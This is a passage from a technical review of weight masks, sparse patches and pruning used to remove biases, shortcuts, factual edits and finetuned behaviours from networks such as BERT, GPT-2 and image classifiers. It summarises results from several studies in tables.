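An operator who wants to remove two behaviours might multiply their masks. The product $M_1 \odot M_2$ keeps a weight only if both masks keep it. If each mask removes 10% of the weights independently of the other, the product removes 19%.

Applying both masks together may not remove both behaviours, because each mask was found without the other in place. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of three intermediate signals, with weights 2, 1 and −1. The first two signals respond to word overlap, and the third responds to both overlap and negation. A positive output favours entailment.

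| Mask | Effect of overlap | Effect of negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Overlap mask, removes the first weight | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Negation mask, removes the third weight | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The overlap mask works because the two remaining overlap weights cancel each other out. The negation mask deletes one of them, so half of the original overlap effect comes back. Meissner and colleagues propose switching between masks and report no results for two masks together.

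Bayazit and colleagues did combine removal masks. They trained masks on a frozen GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to make it worse at predicting chosen facts without harming other knowledge. They then combined three masks that targeted the same facts but came from different random seeds. The table gives the rise in perplexity, so a large number is good for the target facts and bad elsewhere:

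| Weights removed | Share of the masked layers | Target facts | Other facts | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By one mask (average) | 1.2% | +379 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| By any of the three | 3.1% | +1,984 | +44.9 | +4.7 |
| By all three | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 | +2.1 |

Combining the masks suppressed the target facts much more strongly but lost the precision of the individual searches. Removing only the weights that all three masks shared had almost no effect on the target facts. On average, two masks shared only 3–4% of the weights they removed between them. Quite different deletions can therefore suppress the same knowledge, so it is risky to assume that the weights in any one mask are where a behaviour is stored.

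Combining masks can also produce a behaviour that neither mask produces alone. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained masks that keep only the internal signals needed for one operation on a string of symbols, such as reversing it. They then combined pairs of masks by keeping every signal that either mask kept. The combination of the repeating and reversing masks scored 78% on repeating the last symbol, which neither mask could do alone. The same combination scored 80% on plain copying, compared with 90% for the repeating mask and 0% for the reversing mask. A combination of the swapping and reversing masks scored only 45% on reversing, compared with 96% for the reversing mask alone.

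Careful merging can avoid much of the loss. In *CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026), each mask reduces a speech network to the parts that recognise one vowel or consonant. Taking the union of two masks did clearly worse than running them separately. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the mask that keeps more weights dominating, and to weights that one task needs harming the other. Their method merges the masks one matrix at a time and rejects a merge if either task's F1 score falls by more than 0.02. With all 15 vowels merged this way, accuracy was 81.8%, against 82.3% for separate masks. In the full system of 39 sounds, however, only 30.3% of the components were shared across all sounds, so the sounds do not all use the same mask.

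Mondorf, Wei and their co-authors took the union of what their masks keep, whereas multiplying debiasing masks takes the union of what they remove. Their lesson still applies because a search measures each weight's effect with a particular set of other weights present. A safer way to remove two behaviours is to search for one mask using both debiasing losses, or to search for the second mask with the first already on. Either approach requires another search and leaves less freedom to choose masks separately.

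### Sparse additive patches

Other methods also separate a behaviour from the stored weights but return to a different state:

| Design | Switched off | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over finetuned weights | Finetuned model, exactly | Corrected model |
| Sparse additive patch | Core model, exactly | Corrected model |
| Mask over the finetuning change | Model from before finetuning, exactly | Model with the finetuned behaviour |
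| Mask over edited weights | Edited model, exactly | Roughly the model from before the edit |

Hauzenberger and colleagues add a patch $\delta$, whose entries are mostly zero, to the weights, so the corrected network uses $W + \delta$. A mask is the special case in which each nonzero entry is the negative of the stored weight, $\delta = -W \odot (1-M)$. A general patch can also shrink a weight, enlarge it or flip its sign, but it requires storing a value for every weight it changes.

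The core model stays intact as long as the patch remains a separate file. Adding the patch to the model's weights and subtracting it later does not always restore them exactly, because computers round the results. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 to a weight of 0.0123 gives 1.01, and subtracting 1.00 leaves 0.01.

Bias here means that the network's internal numbers reveal a person's gender, age or dialect. To reduce it, Hauzenberger and colleagues train a classifier to predict the attribute from these numbers while the patch learns to make the prediction fail. Two further loss terms preserve task accuracy and keep the patch sparse. The post-hoc version of this training freezes the finetuned core and its task layer, then trains the patch. The parallel version trains them together, so its core differs from the one ordinary finetuning would have produced.

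They tested single patches on predicting occupations from biographies and on detecting hateful or abusive tweets. After training, a fresh classifier tried to recover the attribute, with 50% as chance:

| BERT-base | Occupation accuracy | Gender recovered | Tweet accuracy | Dialect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 84.1 | 67.2 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| All weights trained to hide the attribute | 84.2 | 56.9 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
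| Post-hoc patch | 84.5 | 61.6 | 81.3 | 66.0 |
| Parallel patch | 84.2 | 53.7 | 81.2 | 75.4 |

The post-hoc patch did worse than full retraining on gender but much better on dialect, although Hauzenberger and colleagues warn that the dialect results varied a lot between runs. The debiasing loss also mattered. When they replaced the opposing classifier with a loss that pulls the two groups' average representations together, the post-hoc patch left dialect recoverable at 91.1%.

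For two attributes, they predicted whether a tweet mentions another user, and trained patches against the author's gender and age group. With five age groups, chance is 20%. These are the post-hoc results:

| Patch on BERT-base | Task accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| Gender | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| Age | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
| Gender and age patches added together | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
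| One patch trained for both | 93.6 | 52.6 | 30.9 |

Adding the two patches kept nearly all of each one's effect but lowered task accuracy by more than a point. A single patch trained on both attributes did better on every measure. The patches interfered more on BERT-Mini, a much smaller network. There, adding the age patch raised gender recovery from 55.7% to 59.3%, and adding the gender patch raised age recovery from 34.8% to 37.3%. Small networks may have too few spare weights to keep the corrections separate, but with one dataset and two attributes this is a guess.

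The parallel patches changed as few as 0.01% of the weights, for gender in the tweet data, and as many as 1%, the permitted maximum, for age. In a network of 109 million weights, the values for 1% of the weights take about 4.4 MB, plus space for their positions, so storing values does not necessarily take more space than storing a plain mask.

Another way to leave the core model unchanged is to add small sets of layers, called adapters. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) trains one adapter per attribute, then a further layer to combine them. Removing the adapters restores the original model.

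### Masking the change that finetuning made

An operator may want to go back further, to the model from before finetuning. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, put the mask on the difference between the two models:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change finetuning made. A mask of all zeros restores the base model if finetuning changed nothing outside the masked matrices. Lin and colleagues want to keep a finetuned behaviour while confining it to as small a part of $\Delta W$ as possible, which is the reverse of the aim in debiasing.

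The mask uses one gate for each row and one for each column of a matrix, and a change to an entry is kept only if both of its gates are open. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 gates, compared with 16.8 million if each entry had its own. Training closes gates as long as the loss on the behaviour stays within a set limit. It also adjusts $\Delta W$ so the remaining changes can compensate for the deleted ones.

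They tested four language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The ranges below cover all four:

| Finetuned behaviour | Sparsity of the change | Full finetuning | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "I don't know" | 38–78% | 100% | 97.5–100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 59–84% | 94–100% | 88.5–98% |
| Shakespearean style, scored 0 to 5 | 30–55% | 0.79–1.75 | 0.26–1.18 |

Style was the hardest behaviour to confine, and the mask lost much of it even at the lowest sparsity. Loosening the budget makes the mask sparser but less faithful to the finetuned model. For refusals on the smallest model, it raised sparsity from 72% to 91% and more than tripled the divergence from the finetuned model's outputs.

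If $\Delta W$ is trained along with the mask, a mask of all ones no longer gives the model that finetuning first produced, because the changes themselves have moved. If $\Delta W$ is frozen, a mask of all zeros gives exactly the base model and a mask of all ones gives exactly the finetuned model. Lin and colleagues tried freezing $\Delta W$ for refusals on an 8-billion-weight model. Refusal rates stayed at 98–99%, but the behaviour could not be confined to as few changes. Sparsity reached only 28–34%, compared with 81% when they also trained $\Delta W$.

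Switching the change off restores the four models' refusal rates from before finetuning, which ranged from 25.5% to 76.5% of harmful requests.

### One mask for many factual edits

Even if the earlier weights are gone, a mask may recover some of the earlier behaviour. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, two methods that change a fact in a language model by altering weights in one or a few layers. An edit might make a model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. Holmov and colleagues searched for a mask that deletes some of the edited weights and makes the model answer radium again.

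For ROME, they trained one mask on 3,000 different edits. Each training example used its own edited matrix, which stayed frozen, but all of them shared the mask. The loss rewarded the model for preferring the original answer, for deleting few weights and for staying close to the unedited model's outputs. They then tested the mask on edits it had not been trained on:

| Method and model | Edited layer removed | Original answer preferred | Same top answer as before the edit | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
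|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The ROME mask also worked on ten kinds of fact that were absent from its training data, with 77% success on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama. Where an edit had badly damaged the model's general text prediction, measured by perplexity, the mask repaired some of the damage. But on Llama, and on GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, the mask made text prediction worse than it was after the edit alone.

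A mask of zeros and ones cannot store facts it was never trained on, so the original facts must survive in the remaining weights. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress knowledge instead of overwriting it. They trace the suppression to later attention layers, which respond too strongly to the signal from the edited layer, and find that the mask removes this excess. When they kept the mask on during new ROME edits, the editing success rate fell from 98% to 38%. It is not very surprising that the facts survive, though, since ROME changes only one matrix in the network.

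The mask is less useful for undoing edits than the original matrix, which would reverse all of them without side effects. Training the mask requires the unedited model as a reference, so whoever trains it already has the original weights. The mask could still help someone who has only an edited copy.

### What suppression protects against

A debiasing mask over frozen weights likewise suppresses a behaviour without erasing it. If the mask turns out to harm some users or kinds of input, an operator can switch it off and return to a network whose performance is already known, without retraining.

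If a program does not load the mask, the original network runs with the same matrix sizes and no error message, and the unwanted behaviour returns. The operator therefore needs a test that checks the behaviour itself or confirms that the mask's zeros are in place.

A mask offers no protection against someone who has the original weights, because they can leave it out. Releasing only the product $W \odot M$, in which the masked weights are set to zero, withholds their original values, but further training can sometimes bring a behaviour back without them. If the finetuned model is already public, anyone can restore the missing values by copying them from it.

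## Less biased subnetworks found inside biased text and image classifiers

Meissner and colleagues raised BERT's HANS score by deleting weights and changing nothing else, so the finetuned BERT must have contained a smaller network that relies less on word overlap. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a "functional lottery ticket hypothesis" in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*. It states that a network biased towards a shortcut still contains subnetworks that do better than the full network when the shortcut fails. Later studies looked for such subnetworks in BERT and in image classifiers, and differ mainly in the data they used for the search. Bias here means reliance on a shortcut, even in the image tests where the shortcut is a person's perceived gender.

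### Masks on BERT at a fixed sparsity

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) worked on the same three tasks as Meissner and colleagues. They fixed the sparsity of every matrix in advance, at between 20% and 90%, and adjusted the threshold during training to maintain it. They mostly used product of experts as the debiasing loss. The bias model was a linear classifier that used only hand-made features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, so the method requires knowing the shortcut.

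The masked BERT kept at least 95% of the full model's in-distribution performance with up to 70% of the weights removed. Masks trained with product of experts also beat the finetuned BERT on the out-of-distribution tests at every sparsity from 20% to 70%. Masks trained with the ordinary loss gained a little on HANS and PAWS. Performance collapsed at 90% sparsity.

At high sparsity, a better PAWS score does not necessarily mean a less biased network. Some masks improved on PAWS at the same sparsity where their QQP performance fell sharply. In the PAWS test set, 72% of the pairs are not paraphrases, but a biased BERT calls most of them paraphrases, so a network damaged enough to guess at random can beat it. Liu and colleagues therefore accept a gain on PAWS only if the QQP score holds up.

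They also tested RoBERTa and the larger version of BERT, averaging over four runs:

| Network | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, ordinary finetuning | 87.1 | 68.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained with product of experts | 86.6 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, mask removing 50% | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| BERT-large, ordinary finetuning | 86.8 | 69.4 |
| BERT-large, retrained with product of experts | 86.3 | 76.3 |
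| BERT-large, mask removing 50% | 85.5 | 75.4 |

The benefit carries over to RoBERTa, which relies less on overlap to begin with. Masks achieved almost 90% of retraining's gain on HANS but lost more than twice as much accuracy on MNLI. At 70% sparsity, the search on BERT-large failed for some random seeds, and the average HANS score dropped to 60.2%. Raising the sparsity gradually from 50% to 70% prevented the failures, but the resulting score of 70.2% was hardly better than the unpruned network's.

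Masks this sparse are little help in locating the shortcut, because a fixed quota also takes many weights that BERT can simply do without.

Liu and colleagues compared the trained masks with iterative magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest 10% of the weights, trains the rest for a while and repeats. Trained masks generally outperformed magnitude pruning, although magnitude pruning did better at 90% sparsity on QQP and FEVER. Magnitude pruning also changes the surviving weights, so a good result would not show that the subnetwork existed beforehand.

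Pruning masks did about as well on an ordinarily finetuned BERT as on one already debiased by retraining with product of experts. The debiased BERT's subnetworks kept its performance up to about 70% sparsity but did not improve on it.

They picked each mask by its in-distribution validation score, but considered only masks from the last 30% of training, a choice influenced by the out-of-distribution tests. At low sparsity, the best validation scores came early in training, from masks that still did badly out of distribution. Someone who did not know the shortcut would have had no reason to rule those masks out.

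### Adding unbiased data to the search

To see how good a mask could be, Liu and colleagues added the 30,000 training pairs of HANS to the MNLI data and searched for masks using the ordinary loss. The resulting subnetworks, with 20–70% of the finetuned BERT's weights removed, scored nearly 100% on HANS, and their MNLI accuracy was close to the full model's. An ordinarily finetuned BERT therefore contains a subnetwork that is almost unbiased, as measured by HANS.

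However, this measure is narrow because the HANS training pairs have the same structure as the test pairs. McCoy and his co-authors had found that a BERT trained on such pairs failed completely on a type they held back, and the masks may also be specialised to the types they were trained on. On PAWS and FEVER Symmetric, the same approach narrowed but did not close the gap to the in-distribution score. FEVER Symmetric has no training set, so Liu and colleagues used 708 development pairs, repeated ten times.

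Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, also relied on unbiased data, this time for image classifiers. They used four datasets:

- Biased MNIST shows handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In training, each digit usually has its own colour, while in the test the colours are random.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10 has photographs of ten kinds of object, each usually with its own kind of distortion, such as fog or motion blur.
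- CelebA consists of portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, because most of the blond people are women.
- Two-colour MNIST gives the left and right halves of the background different colours, both of which predict the digit.

They trained a network on the biased images in the ordinary way and froze its weights. They then searched for a mask using a separate set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. This set had 36,000 images for Biased MNIST but only 437 for CelebA. The loss combined the task error with a penalty for any information about the shortcut that a second classifier could read from the network's last hidden layer.

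The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images. The percentages in the first column are the share of training images that fit the shortcut.

| Dataset | Original network | Mask over weights | Mask over neurons | Best retraining method listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 99% | 88.5 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.7% | 46.0 | 89.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Biased MNIST, 99.9% | 10.0 | 22.3 | 19.9 | 94.0 |
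| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 20.5 | 51.6 | 52.0 | 34.4 |
| CelebA | 80.4 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| Two-colour MNIST | 58.9 | 36.4 | – | 73.1 |

Removing whole neurons worked about as well as removing single weights. On Biased MNIST at 99%, the masks removed slightly under half the network, and the second classifier's accuracy at naming the background colour fell from 98% to about 16% (chance is 10%). After magnitude pruning had removed 90% of the weights, that accuracy was still 98%.

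Removing two shortcuts at once on two-colour MNIST lowered average accuracy by more than 22 points. But accuracy became nearly even, at 35–40% whether or not the colours matched the digit. On images where both colours mislead, it rose from 7.7% to 35.9%.

The comparison with retraining favours the masks, because the mask search used unbiased images and most of the other methods did not. A fairer test would have finetuned the full network, or just its last layer, on the same images. Without that test, the 17-point lead on Corrupted CIFAR-10 may be due to the data as much as to the mask.

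### Whether the pruned network can learn the shortcut again

*Debiasing surgeon* also claims in its abstract that the pruned architecture is "incapable of learning a specific bias". If this were true, the mask would also stop the network from relearning the shortcut, even if an operator kept training it on biased data.

The paper's experiments keep the weights frozen and never retrain the pruned network, so they show only that little colour information gets through with those particular weight values. Other values in the same positions might let it through.

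Liu and colleagues ran such a test on BERT. They took the masks they had found using HANS data, reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and finetuned them on MNLI with the ordinary loss. At 50% sparsity, the HANS score fell from nearly 100% to nearly 90%, still far above that of a normally finetuned BERT. Masks found without HANS data also made BERT less prone to shortcuts in later finetuning, but for most of these masks, using a debiasing loss in that finetuning helped clearly more. The choice of which connections to keep can thus make a shortcut harder to learn, but it did not fully prevent BERT from learning it.

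### Why biased data alone misleads the search

Unbiased data is rarely available for a real task, so it matters whether a search for a less biased subnetwork can succeed without it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, examined this using a simple linear classifier with one genuine feature and many shortcut features. The genuine feature always matches the label, while each shortcut feature matches it with probability $p$ in training and ½ at test time. After limited training on biased data, the shortcut features still have positive weights. The ratio $\alpha_i$ is the weight of shortcut feature $i$ divided by the weight of the genuine feature.

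The mask keeps the genuine weight with probability $\pi_g$ and shortcut weight $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The training error is then at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\,\bigl(\pi_g+(2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i\pi_i\bigr)^2}{4\sum_i\alpha_i^2+1}\right)$$

When $p$ is above ½, keeping any shortcut weight lowers this bound. In the test, $p=½$, so the factor $2p-1$ is zero and the shortcut weights no longer help. Searching with only biased data still creates an incentive to keep them.

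Park and colleagues then mix in a share $\phi$ of counterexamples, whose shortcut features point to the wrong label. The factor becomes $2p(1-\phi)-1$, which is zero when $\phi = 1-\frac{1}{2p}$. For $p=0.99$, almost half the examples (49.5%) have to be counterexamples before the search stops favouring the shortcut.

These are loose upper bounds on the error. With ten shortcut features, each half as strong as the genuine one, the training bound is 0.4% if the mask keeps everything. If the mask keeps only the genuine weight, the bound is 167%, although the true error would be zero because the genuine feature is always right. The formula therefore illustrates why a search might keep shortcut weights, but it does not prove that it will.

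Their experiments are more convincing. They tested Zhang and colleagues' mask search, which uses an ordinary loss, on coloured MNIST digits with only 0.5% counterexamples. It reached 61.0% accuracy on unbiased images, slightly below the 62.4% of a normally trained network. Their own method, which gives counterexamples more influence, reached 93.4%, but it also trains the surviving weights after pruning, so the mask alone does not account for that score. In a separate comparison with 1% counterexamples, extra training on the counterexamples raised accuracy from 43.1% to 73.2% without pruning, and to 84.8% when the network was pruned first.

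Park and colleagues found counterexamples without anyone having to label them. They trained another network with a loss that makes it concentrate on easy examples, then counted a training image as a counterexample if this network misclassified it. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples, this method found 75% of them, and 86% of the images it selected were counterexamples. In a cruder version, which stopped ordinary training early, only 20% of the selected images were counterexamples, and final accuracy fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the best rival's 34.6%.

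### How BISE searches the biased training set

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) introduced Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), which searches for a mask using the original biased training set. They could not simply reuse the method from *Debiasing surgeon*, because an earlier check showed that running it on biased data lowered Biased MNIST accuracy from 88.9% to 80.6%.

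BISE prunes whole neurons and filters. A filter is a small pattern detector that an image network slides across the picture. Each one has a score $m_i$, which starts at zero, and its output $h_i$ becomes

$$\hat{h}_i = h_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(m_i/\tau)\ge 0.5\}$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method needs only 240 scores for the Biased MNIST network, 3,840 for the 11-million-weight ResNet-18 used on photographs, and 46,848 for BERT.

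The temperature $\tau$ begins at 1 and halves every ten epochs. It never affects which gates are open, since $\sigma(m_i/\tau)$ is at least 0.5 exactly when $m_i$ is at least 0. What it changes is how fast the scores can move. With the straight-through estimator in place of the step, the score gradient contains the slope of the sigmoid:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\sigma(m_i/\tau)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m_i/\tau)\bigr)$$

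For a score of 0.1, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at a temperature of 1, about 2 at 0.1, and 0.0045 at 0.01. As the temperature falls, scores that are still near zero first become more responsive, then settle on one side of zero. On Biased MNIST, lowering the temperature below 0.01 made no further difference.

BISE reweights the training loss to give counterexamples more influence. Suppose there are $C$ classes and a share $\rho$ of the training data fits the shortcut. BISE multiplies the loss on each example that fits the shortcut by $\frac{1}{C\rho}$, and the loss on each counterexample by $\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$. For ten digits and $\rho=0.99$, these weights are about 0.1 and 90. Counterexamples then make up 1% of the images but 90% of the total weight, which is the share they would have if the colours were random.

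BISE trains an extra classifier to predict the shortcut feature, such as the background colour, from the network's last hidden layer. It then measures the mutual information between the predicted and true colours, which is zero if the predictions carry no information about the colour. The mask's loss is the reweighted task loss plus this mutual information. BISE keeps training the classifier as the mask learns to remove colour information from the layer.

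In an ablation on Biased MNIST at 99%, reweighting accounted for most of the gain:

| Loss used in the search | Accuracy | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 5.8% |
| Ordinary, with the information penalty | 91.1 | 18.7% |
| Reweighted | 96.0 | 18.5% |
| Reweighted, with the information penalty | 96.1 | 20.9% |

The extra classifier made almost no difference to accuracy, though it increased sparsity when the loss was not reweighted. After the full search, a new classifier still predicted the colour correctly in 82% of cases, compared with 98% for the original network. The pruned network therefore retained much of the colour information, even though its answers were mostly correct. *Debiasing surgeon* reports 16%, but for the classifier the mask had been trained to defeat, which is an easier test to pass.

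### BISE's accuracy and computing cost

De Moura Matos and colleagues compared BISE with published retraining methods on the same kinds of images and on CivilComments, a set of online comments. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions something sensitive, such as gender. For CivilComments, the table gives accuracy on the worst of four groups (toxic or not, with or without a sensitive mention). The other figures are average accuracy on unbiased tests.

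| Dataset | Original | Mask alone | Mask, then finetuning | Best retraining method listed | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 21% |
| Biased MNIST, 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 35% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 95% | 47.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 51.1 | 39% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 99.5% | 22.0 | 21.9 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 58% |
| CelebA | 76.5 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 55% |
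| Two-colour MNIST | 58.2 | 60.3 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 17% |
| CivilComments | 59.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 80.4 | – |

The mask alone worked well on Biased MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments. It gave no improvement on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, and at 99% it averaged 23.1%, below the original network's 26.9%, with results varying very widely between seeds. On Two-colour MNIST it gained only two points. On these last two datasets, most or all of the improvement came from finetuning the surviving weights with the reweighted loss, so switching the mask off would not restore the original network.

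The list of competing methods for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is incomplete. *Debiasing surgeon* includes a retraining method called uLA, which reached 74.5% at the 95% level, compared with 57.2% for BISE. BISE is therefore not the most accurate option on that dataset, even with finetuning.

On CelebA, pruning cut the number of arithmetic operations per image from 1,819 million to 822 million. De Moura Matos and colleagues do not report running times, so the actual speed-up may be smaller.

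The search is slow at the default settings. It halves the temperature ten times over 100 epochs, and trains the extra classifier for 50 epochs before the first halving and after each one, which adds 550 epochs. Ordinary training on Biased MNIST took 80 epochs. Much less training may be enough for the search. Halving the temperature every epoch and training the extra classifier for one epoch at a time each gave 95.9% instead of 96.1%, but no experiment combined the two.

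They also compared pruning by the learned ranking of filters with magnitude and random pruning at the same sparsity, a control that Meissner and colleagues' study lacks. Accuracy fell quickly under random pruning, and magnitude pruning never beat the original network. The gain therefore depends on which filters are removed and is not a side effect of making the network smaller.

### The labels and counterexamples BISE still needs

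BISE does not need an unbiased training set, but the reweighting and the extra classifier both require a label for the shortcut feature of every training example. For Biased MNIST, this is a colour label for each image.

An undertrained bias model can supply these labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained one for a single epoch and used its predictions. On CelebA, BISE reached 87.5% with these predictions and 89.7% with true labels, although they averaged over the three best seeds for this test. On Biased MNIST at 99%, the drop was 0.3 points, since the bias model's predictions were almost the same as the colours.

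Several of the best results also relied partly on an unbiased validation set. Where one was available, it was used to choose the mask with the highest accuracy. This hardly mattered on CelebA, but on CivilComments the selected mask scored 80.4%, compared with 67.9% for the mask from the end of the search. More than half of the 20.8-point gain on CivilComments therefore depended on having unbiased data for choosing the mask.

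Reweighting cannot help if the training set has no counterexamples. At the 99.7% bias level, Biased MNIST has roughly 180 counterexamples among 60,000 images, and the mask still raised accuracy by almost 25 points. At 99.9%, with about 60 counterexamples, accuracy with the mask reached only 15.7%. Finetuning raised this to 60.5%.

When BISE also updated the batch normalisation layers' running averages during the search, accuracy at the 99.7% level rose from 90.8% to 94.0%, with little extra computation.

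### Whether the original network used the subnetwork

All these results show that a better subnetwork exists, but not that the original network was using it. Suppose a unit adds three signals: the shortcut with weight 1, the genuine evidence with weight 1, and the same evidence again with weight −1. The last two cancel out, so the output depends only on the shortcut. A mask that removes the first and third weights makes the output depend only on the genuine evidence, which had no influence before.

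In a realistic example, Liu and colleagues also trained masks on a pretrained BERT without first finetuning it for the task. Below 50% sparsity, masks trained with a product-of-experts loss did about as well as a BERT retrained with the same loss. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the search had built the behaviour from weights that served other purposes.

Finetuning still seems to help, though. At 70% sparsity, a search that started from the pretrained weights improved more slowly and ended with worse results, especially on HANS. Starting after 20,000 steps of ordinary finetuning, a little over half the usual number, was almost as good as starting after finetuning had finished. Ordinary finetuning therefore gives BERT abilities that a less biased subnetwork can use, even though BERT also learns the shortcut from it.

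In the image experiments, the original network's accuracy roughly shows how much it used the genuine evidence. In the Biased MNIST test, the colour matches the digit in one image in ten, so a network that uses only colour scores 10%. At the 99% level, the original network scored 89%, so it was clearly already using shape to recognise most digits. The mask reduced the influence of colour on this skill.

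At the 99.9% level, the original network scored 10% and no mask search found a good subnetwork, even with unbiased images. The training images contained enough information, because one retraining method reached 94% with them. The trained network itself lacked something the search needed, which suggests that a mask search on a small image classifier cannot build the required skill from just any weights.

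Nahon and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Biased MNIST after ten epochs, when the network scored only 16.7%. Their mask raised this to 46.4%, though results varied widely between seeds. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the 99.5% level, masks raised accuracy from 20.5% to about 52% while removing less than a tenth of the network. Because the masks removed so little, it is more plausible that the network had already learned to recognise the objects but the shortcut was overriding this in most of its predictions.

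## Gender associations in BERT and what a mask says about where bias sits

A shortcut produces wrong answers on a test such as HANS, so researchers can use labelled examples to train against it. A stereotype is harder to catch this way, because no label marks an error if BERT treats "nurse" as closer to "she" than to "he". Joniak and Aizawa searched for masks that weaken such stereotyped associations between gender and other words in pretrained BERT-base, before any finetuning on a task. Their main aim was to find out where the network stores this gender bias.

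### A loss for separating "nurse" from "she"

The loss comes from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, who used it to finetune BERT's weights. It needs a list of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and a list of stereotyped words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each of BERT's 12 layers represents every word in a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers. The loss pushes the vectors of stereotyped words to be orthogonal to those of gendered words, which means that their dot product is zero:

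$$L = \alpha \sum_{t,\,x,\,a} \bigl(v(a)^\top E(t,x)\bigr)^2 + \beta \sum_{x',\,w} \bigl\lVert E(w,x') - E_{\text{pre}}(w,x')\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $v(a)$ is the average vector of the gendered word $a$, and $E(t,x)$ is the vector of the stereotyped word $t$ in sentence $x$. If "she" has the vector (1, 2) and "nurse" has (3, 1), their dot product is 5 and the pair adds 25 to the first sum. Changing the vector of "nurse" to (2, −1) reduces the pair's contribution to zero. The second sum covers every word $w$ in sentences $x'$ that contain gendered words, and penalises moving those words' vectors away from their original values $E_{\text{pre}}$.

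The loss penalises even a neutral "nurse" vector, one equally similar to "he" and "she". Some of what the mask removes may therefore be ordinary meaning, such as the fact that a nurse is a person.

The loss can use the vectors from all layers or only the last, and can apply to the stereotyped word alone ("token") or to every word in its sentence ("sentence"). Joniak and Aizawa tried all four combinations.

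### Scores for blocks and whole heads

Each layer of BERT-base has 12 attention heads, which pass information between words in parallel. Each head uses part of each of four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much information each word receives from the others, the value matrix computes that information, and the output matrix passes on the result. Joniak and Aizawa pruned only these matrices, which hold a third of the encoder's weights, so their masks cannot show whether the feed-forward matrices also encode gender bias.

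They divided each matrix into square blocks and trained one score $S$ per block, with all weights frozen. The mask keeps a block if $\sigma(S)>\tau$. The threshold $\tau$ rises from 0 to 0.1 during training. At first the mask keeps everything, and by the end it removes blocks with scores below about −2.2. Blocks of 32 by 32 weights require 27,648 scores, blocks of 64 by 64 require 6,912, and blocks of 128 by 128 require 1,728. Training with blocks of 256 by 256 or larger had trouble converging.

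To prune whole attention heads, Joniak and Aizawa gave each head a single score that controls its part of the value matrix. They used the value matrix because a head's output becomes zero only when its values are zero. If its queries or keys are all zero, the head weights every word equally and still produces an output.

### SEAT and the stereotype score

SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures bias in the vectors. It places words in simple sentences and computes $s(w)$, a word's average similarity to male terms minus its average similarity to female terms. It then compares two groups of words, such as science words $X$ and arts words $Y$:

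$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over both groups}}$$

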